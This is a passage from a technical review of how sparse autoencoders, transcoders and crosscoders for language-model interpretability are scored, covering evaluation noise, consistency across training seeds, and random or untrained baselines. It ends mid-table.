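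On SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, binary skip transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on the unweighted average score at every layer and L0 tested, but were often worse when the average was weighted by frequency. Some binary latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Binary dictionaries also added more loss. The researchers suggest that information once held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents.

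The order did not change on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B.

| SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing F1, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing F1, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection F1, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection F1, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This result comes from a single training run, and weighted averages from small samples are unreliable. The researchers scored 100 latents per layer. If 1% of latents activate very often and are hard to explain, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time, and the weighted score will then look much better than it should.

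The paper's text and table do not match on probing. The text describes binary dictionaries as worse until the researchers trained them further on the model's predictions, but in the table they are ahead at three of four layers both before and after the extra training.

Quirke and colleagues also sorted a binary dictionary's latents by fuzzing score into groups with equal total activity and deleted one group at a time. Almost every deletion had the same effect on the model's loss, and only two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. Within a dictionary, then, the fuzzing score mostly doesn't predict how much the model's output depends on a latent.

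Nobody has tested whether frequency weighting would reverse the advantage of transcoders over SAEs. It probably wouldn't on Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries, because their transcoders had fewer very frequent latents than their SAEs did.

### False model-specific latents in crosscoders

Crosscoders can compare two versions of a model, such as a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has one value, computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction for the base model is close to zero, the concept it represents seems to exist only in the chat model.

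Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual training loss produces many false cases. It penalises each latent's value times the combined length of its two directions, which causes two errors:

- Complete shrinkage removes a weak direction that should be there. Suppose a latent's value is 1 and its direction in the base model should have length 0.1. With a penalty coefficient of $\lambda$, the best length is $0.1 - \lambda/2$, so any $\lambda$ of 0.2 or more sets it to zero.
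- Latent decoupling splits a shared concept in two. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 costs 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together also cost 2, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared latent.

BatchTopK training limits the number of active latents and does not penalize length. The split then uses two active latents instead of one, and a weak direction adds no penalty.

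Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with an L0 of about 100. To check each apparently chat-only latent, they compared how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations with how well it explains the chat model's. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the penalised crosscoder failed this check, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

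The two crosscoders scored the same on a general fidelity test. The researchers added each crosscoder's representation of the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close its predictions came to the real chat model's. Both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. They differed when the researchers selected latents by comparing direction lengths. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the penalised crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse.

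Explanation scores revealed part of the problem, as they were lower for the penalised crosscoder's false latents. The two crosscoders had similar scores for latents unaffected by either error. Ranking the crosscoders by their number of chat-only latents would have favoured the wrong one, because the penalised crosscoder appeared to find many more.

These results rank crosscoders against each other, not against SAEs trained separately on the two models. Minder and colleagues say their check might find chat-specific latents in other kinds of dictionary, which would make the crosscoder less necessary.

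### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. In the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, the prediction for layer $\ell'$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Equal L0 is hard to define when comparing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. If a concept affects three layers, three separate transcoders may need one active latent each, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one in total. A cross-layer transcoder also has many more weights for the same number of latents. For a 12-layer model, it has 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

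Measuring reconstruction layer by layer can also miss errors that build up across layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, when cross-layer reconstructions replace all the MLP outputs, the model's most likely next token matches the original's on only about half of prompts. Researchers usually study a version that adds back the reconstruction error for a specific prompt. This makes the match exact, so that version's accuracy is not evidence of how good the dictionary is.

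*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two designs at equal sparsity on an image model. They performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs, but both performed much worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. The paper goes on to use cross-layer transcoders because they show how one layer contributes to another, which none of the scores measures.

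Shabalin and Piotrowski take their preliminary results as a sign that those cross-layer connections may not reflect the model's real computation. In two public cross-layer transcoders, latents that relied more on writing to later layers resembled the model's own neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. However, a latent could also differ from every individual neuron because it combines several.

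No published study seems to compare SAEs, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on the same language model using both explanation scores and added loss. A fair comparison would need to train each method on the same text, use each to replace the same MLPs, and count active latents over the whole model rather than layer by layer.

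## How much of a ranking is noise

Most of the transcoder comparisons trained one dictionary of each kind and scored each once. Even if neither dictionary is better, their scores can differ because of chance in evaluation or training, or because of a setting such as how many latents a test deletes. Chanin measured all three effects in his May 2026 audit of SAEBench.

### Scoring one dictionary five times

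Chanin ran each test five times on the same public dictionary, a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed. Any spread in the results is therefore noise from the test.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
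| SCR, 10 deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SAEBench probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who scores two dictionaries once each. Suppose the dictionaries are equally good, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of the two errors add up, so the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known, a gap would have to exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$, to be significant at the usual 95% level. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The *t* distribution for five runs allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78:

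$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If two SAEs have explanation scores of 0.839 and 0.850, the gap of 0.011 is below the threshold of 3.93 standard deviations (3.93 × 0.004, or 0.016), so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Two equally good dictionaries would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Scoring each SAE three times and comparing the averages lowers the threshold to about 2.3 standard deviations, or 0.009, which the same gap would exceed. Chanin gives the multiplier as 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but his formula gives 2.3 and 1.5.

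TPP is the noisiest score. With 50 deletions, another dictionary would have to score 0.177, nearly double this one's mean, for us to tell from a single run that it was better. With 10 deletions, the mean is 0.025 and the smallest difference we can detect from a single run is 0.039, so we can't distinguish this dictionary from one that scores zero.

Some published differences are too large to be explained by this kind of noise. In SAEBench, Matryoshka dictionaries beat the other types on SCR by 30–40%. With 20 deletions, the mean SCR here is 0.263, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, which is well above the threshold of 0.031. Results based on fewer latents are less reliable. Wang and colleagues averaged explanation scores over 100 latents per dictionary instead of 1,000, which should make the noise about three times larger and raise the threshold to around 0.05.

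RAVEL's overall score is much more stable than the two scores it averages. The cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the two errors were unrelated, it would be about 0.013. So when one score rises between runs, the other must fall by almost the same amount, probably because the learned mask selects a few more latents in some runs than in others. Ranking dictionaries on cause or isolation alone would partly measure run-to-run differences in the mask.

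### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also tracked the scores during training. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 checkpoints of each. Reconstruction, probing, automated explanation and RAVEL's overall score improved throughout. For all four dictionaries, TPP rose with 10 deletions but fell with 50 or more. SCR with 10 deletions fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens after the warm-up period, the declines total about 0.09 and 0.05, more than evaluation noise would explain.

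Chanin treats a score that falls during training as evidence of a bad test, assuming that more training should produce a better dictionary. That assumption is questionable because Karvonen and colleagues found that feature absorption grows during training, and a test that detected this damage would be right to give a lower score. But absorption doesn't easily explain the TPP results, where scores for the same dictionaries rise with training if the experimenter deletes 10 latents and fall if they delete 50. The synthetic tests, where the true features are known, are stronger evidence against both scores.

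### Four variants and three training seeds

Researchers usually compare dictionaries that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sets of latents (one to four) had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. He trained each variant from three random seeds for 300 million tokens and scored all 12 dictionaries at nine checkpoints after a warm-up.

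He then split the variance of each score into three parts: the difference between the variants' averages (the signal), the difference between seeds of the same variant, and the change between checkpoints of a single run.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, overall | 25% | 26% | 49% |
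| Automated explanation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SAEBench probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: the share of latents that ever activate, three measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. Since the three reconstruction scores measure nearly the same thing, the seven amount to about four independent scores.

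The 20% mark is a slightly awkward criterion because it penalizes a score for real improvement during training, which is included in the checkpoint share. TPP with 500 deletions has a variant share of only 5%, but different seeds put the four variants in nearly the same order (average rho of +0.87). RAVEL's overall score passes the mark, but its orders correlate at only +0.20 between seeds. TPP's stable order isn't reassuring, though, because 500 deletions is one of the settings where its score falls with training.

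Nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 deletions and SAEBench's one-latent probing, ranked a different variant first with each of the three seeds. If a score chose winners at random, this would happen 3/8 of the time, or in about 13 of 34 scores, so Chanin treats the nine only as an illustration. Another nine scores ranked the same variant first with every seed, compared with about two expected by chance, so some scores in the panel carry real signal, but not all do.

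For one-latent probing, 71% of the variance comes from the training seed, so researchers would have to train more dictionaries, not just rescore the same one, to make the comparison much more reliable. For TPP, most of the variance is between checkpoints, so averaging over several of them should help.

### Agreement between scores

Chanin next measured how well the scores agree by computing Spearman's rho between each pair's rankings of the four dictionaries in a panel. He left out scores that varied less between dictionaries than between checkpoints. The average rho was +0.44 for the four very different dictionaries and +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. On the variants, SAEBench probing with one latent and with ten gave a rho of −0.4, even though these are two settings of the same test.

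With only four items, a single rho is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders, nine have a rho of −0.4 or lower with any given ranking, so two unrelated scores would produce a rho this low more than a third of the time. The +0.44 may also overstate the agreement, because the scores it averages include near-duplicates such as squared error and explained variance, which are bound to agree.

Differences between training seeds can't explain the +0.08, because all the scores ranked the same four dictionaries from one seed. The disagreement must come from either evaluation noise or scores that measure different things, and this panel is too small to separate the two. Low agreement among similar dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that interpretability is several quantities, but better evidence that a researcher choosing between small changes to a training method could justify almost any choice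 by picking a score that favors it.

### Why 113 probing tasks work better

Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to two design choices. First, it uses 113 datasets instead of five, which averages out the peculiarities of individual datasets. Second, it chooses the strength of the probe's regularisation (a penalty on its weights) by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. This makes the result depend less on a fixed setting that may suit some datasets and not others.

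Using more datasets probably can't explain the whole reduction in evaluation noise. If each dataset contributed an independent error of the same size, going from five datasets to 113 would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. For one-latent probing on the 65,000-latent Gemma dictionary, it fell by a factor of about nine, from 0.009 to 0.001. But these figures are rounded and come from five runs each, and on a public Llama dictionary both tests had a standard deviation of 0.003.

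Averaging over more datasets should also reduce the variation in scores between training seeds. A dictionary may happen to lack a good latent for one language or profession, which shifts an average over five datasets much more than an average over 113. Consistent with this, the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance in SAEBench's one-latent probing but only 8% in sae-probes.

Even sae-probes, with 16 latents, ranked a different Matryoshka variant best for each training seed. Its scores differed 5–7 times as much among the four very different dictionaries as they did between checkpoints, compared with 14 times for squared error.

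### Latents that appear in only one run

The effect of the training seed is easier to understand by looking at the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

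Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some latents must be much more reproducible than others.

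Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they ignored the encoder and used a different model and a narrower dictionary.

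The latents that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable latent to compensate. Deleting the stable latents still harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

But the unstable latents cover similar regions of activation space from seed to seed, so they aren't random noise. For example, suppose some activations spread evenly over a plane. Three latents 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point in the plane, and so can the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared even though both sets can rebuild the whole plane.

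Unstable latents can also be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that had no close counterpart in the other SAE, yet its description scored 0.87. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found 4.5 times as many perfect explanation scores among stable latents as among unstable ones.

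### Consistency as a score

If good dictionaries should contain latents that come back, consistency could itself be a score. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report it as a standard measure. Their measure works like SynthSAEBench's direction match, with a second trained dictionary in place of the true features:

$$\text{consistency}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(a_i, a'_j)|$$

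Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions, $n$ is the number of latents, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings.

On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that consistency between seeds rose and fell with recovery of the true features. TopK SAEs reached a recovery score of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty. But the data had only 16 features in 8 dimensions, and by a rough calculation two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs may have learned almost nothing. We can also infer little about real dictionaries from this toy problem, because their chance scores are much lower, about 0.15 for 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

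A theorem supports the TopK result. If a dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, with exactly *k* latents per input, and no two sets of latent values give the same output, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its latents. The theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for the toy problem, but the experiment succeeded with 50,000. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be consistent.

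On language-model activations, Song and colleagues measured a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This figure and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found could both be true of the same pair of dictionaries, because the first is an average similarity and the second is the share of latents that pass a cut-off of 0.7. If 42% of the latents matched with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest with 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would pass. Pairs with higher consistency also had more similar explanations.

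A larger synthetic study, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), is more convincing. It used 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 true features, and varied how unevenly the features occurred. Across methods and settings, consistency between seeds had a rank correlation of 0.88 with recovery of the true directions. The correlation was 0.98 when using the latents' values instead of their directions. In this study's data, then, methods that give consistent results across seeds usually do so because they recover the true features.

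A high consistency score doesn't guarantee this, however. GPT-2's own neurons are the same on every run, so they would have a consistency of exactly 1, yet sparse dictionaries are supposed to improve on them. A method could also score well by learning the same popular direction many times, as happened when Choi and colleagues tested versions of their own method with parts removed.

Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the sparse combination of latents that fits best, then recalculates the chosen latents' values without the sparsity penalty. It also penalises pairs of latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. Without the penalty on such pairs, dictionary consistency on the image model CLIP was 0.85 instead of 0.78, but the dictionary had 5,564 duplicate latents instead of one. On Pythia-160M, consistency was 0.84 instead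 of 0.81, with 3,191 duplicates instead of none. Ranking by consistency alone would have selected the worse version both times, so to be useful, a consistency score needs to be reported with a count of duplicate and dead latents.

### Does consistency follow reconstruction?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the two can come apart during training. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, loss recovered was only modestly below the level of the 500-million-token SAEs. Using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose, they found far fewer shared latents:

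| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared with reference | ReLU, shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures lack a baseline, and a second 500-million-token SAE trained from another seed might also share well under half its latents with the reference. The figures probably also overstate the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position number in both SAEs (2782, for example), which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all began from one random seed, so matches between them may reflect the shared start.

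The relationship between consistency and reconstruction also depends on what the researcher varies. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training, which improves reconstruction, increased the overlap between seeds. But wider dictionaries and higher L0, which also improve reconstruction, reduced the overlap. Someone choosing a width by consistency would therefore pick a narrower dictionary than someone choosing by reconstruction error.

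The evidence conflicts on which type of dictionary is most consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and ReLU kept its advantage at equal sparsity. This roughly reverses the order on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, where ReLU comes last. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in a toy problem, but they set its *k* to the true number of active features, which is unknown for a language model. ReLU also leads in the results from Ghosh and colleagues, but they did not compare the types at equal sparsity. At least some of their ReLU dictionaries had an L0 of around 1,000, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK.

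Choi and colleagues compared methods at matched sparsity and found similar reconstruction but different consistency. Averaged over two vision and two language models, ConSDL scored 0.84 for the consistency of latent directions, 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The order of the other methods also changed with the definition of consistency. Matching pursuit SAEs were almost as consistent as ConSDL in their directions but much less consistent in the values they assigned to latents. ReLU and TopK SAEs were more consistent in their values and less so in their directions.

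SAEs can have highly consistent latents and still reconstruct well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the latents that had recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, while SAEs built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. However, training a pool of stable latents further made some of them less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run help reconstruction a little.

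Consistency doesn't predict probing performance well either. When probing with one latent on the 113 sae-probes tasks, ConSDL scored 0.73 on Pythia-160M, tying the best SAEs, and 0.74 on GPT-2, where the best score was 0.75. Matching pursuit SAEs, whose directions were nearly as consistent, scored 0.67 on both models, the lowest of the seven methods.

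## Random and untrained dictionaries as a control

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary that had learned nothing would score. Training a dictionary several times shows only how much its score varies by chance. Researchers have estimated the baseline by keeping part of a dictionary random, and by training ordinary dictionaries on untrained networks.

### What a null test can show

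In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for interpretability methods by running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the property being studied and seeing whether it still finds something.

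A dictionary's score is evidence of real features only if a dictionary without them would usually score lower. Suppose a trained dictionary scores 0.90, a partly random one scores 0.88, and each score is uncertain by about 0.02. A score of 0.90 is then nearly as likely for the partly random dictionary as for the trained one, so it is weak evidence of which kind produced it. If the partly random dictionary had scored 0.55, a score of 0.90 would be strong evidence.

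A formal test needs many controls. If $b$ of $N$ random controls score at least as high as the trained dictionary, the usual estimate of the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$. With three controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, and at least 19 are needed to reach 0.05. Researchers with fewer controls have to assume something about how the scores are distributed to reach that level.

Randomising a whole network tests whether a finding depends on training at all, and randomising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating such controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same network might all beat them.

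### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues followed their synthetic experiment, in which dictionaries with good reconstruction missed most of the true features, with tests on real language models. They trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three baselines:

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
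- In the soft-frozen baseline, a latent's direction can move, but training pulls it back whenever its cosine similarity with its starting direction falls below 0.8.

The experiments covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each was trained on 500 million tokens at an L0 between 80 and 320. The baselines started from the same weights as the ordinary dictionaries and were trained on the same data in the same order.

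The abstract reports that the baselines match full training on explanation scores (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full training), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The introduction adds variance explained, at 0.79 against 0.85. But no single baseline achieved all four figures. The table's results are for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, and all except the explanation score are averaged over three runs.

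| Dictionary | Variance explained | Explanation score | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for variance explained, explanation and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen baseline. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which is the best baseline at probing but the worst at RAVEL. One matching baseline is enough to cast doubt on a score, so it is fair to choose the best baseline for each score when testing them separately. But this doesn't show that a single partly random dictionary could pass all four tests, and none of these did.

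Each curve across L0 values comes from one run, as does the explanation score, which uses 200 latents per dictionary. The paper gives the soft-frozen score as 0.88 in the text and 0.87 in the abstract. Chanin's noise estimate for 1,000 latents implies a threshold of roughly 0.035 for 200, if most of the noise comes from which latents are drawn. The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is below that threshold, so the data can't show that full training is better than soft-frozen training, or that the two are equal.

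Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether full training was significantly better than each baseline. They made 30 comparisons per score, across two dictionary types, three layers and five baselines (the frozen encoder and frozen decoder each had two kinds of random start). Full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for RAVEL. So most of the baselines did measurably worse even on the scores they supposedly match, though the soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse on RAVEL.

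### How random the baselines are

The baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the dictionary is still trained. The frozen-decoder baseline for Gemma has a fully trained encoder with about 170 million weights. Its good probing score shows that probing doesn't require learned decoder directions, which is unsurprising because probing and explanation scores depend only on the encoder.

The frozen encoder is a better control for these two scores, and the gap between it and full training is wider. Its one-latent probing accuracy was 0.638, compared with 0.721 for full training, and only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

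Even 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to width, and a rough calculation supports them. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. But the best of $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions has a similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

which is 0.1 for 73,728 latents. A wide random dictionary will therefore contain a few latents that lean slightly towards almost any concept, and the probe picks those.

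The soft-frozen decoder has much more freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent's random start is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the baseline can't have learned meaningful directions. It is true that no latent could point exactly at the feature, but a latent could still point partly towards it. If $s$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, the constraint allows

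$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. This latent has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times as much as a typical random direction. The soft-frozen baseline is therefore closer to a handicapped dictionary than to a random one.

Tightening the constraint tests how much this freedom matters. The last row is a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to a feature at right angles | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
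|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and RAVEL scores barely change between 0.80 and 0.95. But when the directions can't move at all, RAVEL scores drop sharply while probing scores don't, so even a little learning in the decoder helps with editing.

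They chose the 0.8 limit after noticing that one JumpReLU dictionary explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training, when most directions had hardly moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%. They suggest that dictionaries may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

Agreement between training seeds is evidence against the strongest form of this idea. If two latents from different seeds both moved towards the same feature as far as the constraint allows, their similarity would be about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Paulo and Belrose found that 30–42% of latents in ordinary dictionaries matched a latent from a second run with a similarity of at least 0.7. Those latents must have moved much further from their random starts than the soft-frozen baseline permits.

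### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the dictionary normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on several versions of each. One version was the trained model. Others had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either including the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) or leaving them as trained. Another had the weights from before training. As a negative control, they replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

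A language model explained 100 latents per SAE, and a judge used the explanations in a fuzzing test. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger for small models. Earlier work by Anthropic also found that explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

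The most likely reason for the overlap is that a random network still preserves the identity of its input tokens. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is the same sparse sum with different directions. An SAE can then learn a latent for a word such as "nature", and a judge can easily predict where that latent is active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy data that random layers make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains the language-model results.

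They measured how simple the latents were by the entropy of their activity across tokens, which is 0 bits for a latent active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. But the noise control had consistently high entropy, even though its tokens carried no meaning. Entropy therefore distinguishes trained from randomised networks, but a ranking by entropy would place the noise control high.

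Replies on a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the explanation score. One commenter pointed out that the paper's three sampled latents from random networks were each active on a single token, and that such latents are the easiest to explain. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's 2023 control with a random one-layer model, which produced many single-token latents too, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Another commenter expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection than those from real ones. These replies are close to the position of Heap and colleagues, who argue that a high average explanation score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

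Some other measures do separate trained from random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found high explanation scores for SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the latents did not recur across seeds as they do in the trained model. On chess, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more board structure from a trained model than from one with random weights. This makes sense because no single token reveals the board position, so the model has to work it out from many moves.

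*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clear separation between trained and random models without using dictionaries. Its method searches a model's raw activation dimensions for ones that detect a given feature and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 after training and 0.608 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B 0.763 and 0.603, and Mistral 7B 0.844 and 0.679. The random models score above chance because similarities between token embeddings persist through the random layers, which fits Heap and colleagues' explanation.

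### Failing to certify features but still ranking dictionaries

A score that can't show whether a dictionary's features are real may still rank trained dictionaries sensibly, if it starts high for random dictionaries and rises with quality. One-latent probing did this in Chanin's synthetic tests, where its scores tracked how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the fully trained dictionary had a higher average probing score than every baseline, for both dictionary types and on all three layers. Some of the gaps were tiny, but a score unrelated to training would not be higher for the trained dictionary every time.

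The floor matters for RAVEL because an edit that does nothing gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which puts the floor at about 0.49. One Llama baseline that failed completely during training scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.500.

On Gemma's layer 12, subtracting that floor lowers the fully trained dictionary's score from 0.720 to 0.23 and the frozen decoder's from 0.554 to 0.064. The frozen decoder then achieves 28% of the trained score, compared with 77% before subtraction. At Gemma's layer 19 and Llama's layer 16, the fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries scored only 0.512 and 0.533, so the baselines match them mainly because none of the edits worked well.

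### Subtracting a baseline

Instead of a theoretical floor, a researcher could subtract the score of a frozen baseline and rank dictionaries by the difference. This can change the ranking only when the dictionaries have different baseline scores, as they do between layers and models. The table applies this method to one-latent probing with BatchTopK dictionaries.

| Model and layer | Fully trained | Minus frozen decoder | Minus soft-frozen decoder | Minus frozen encoder |
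|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.721 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
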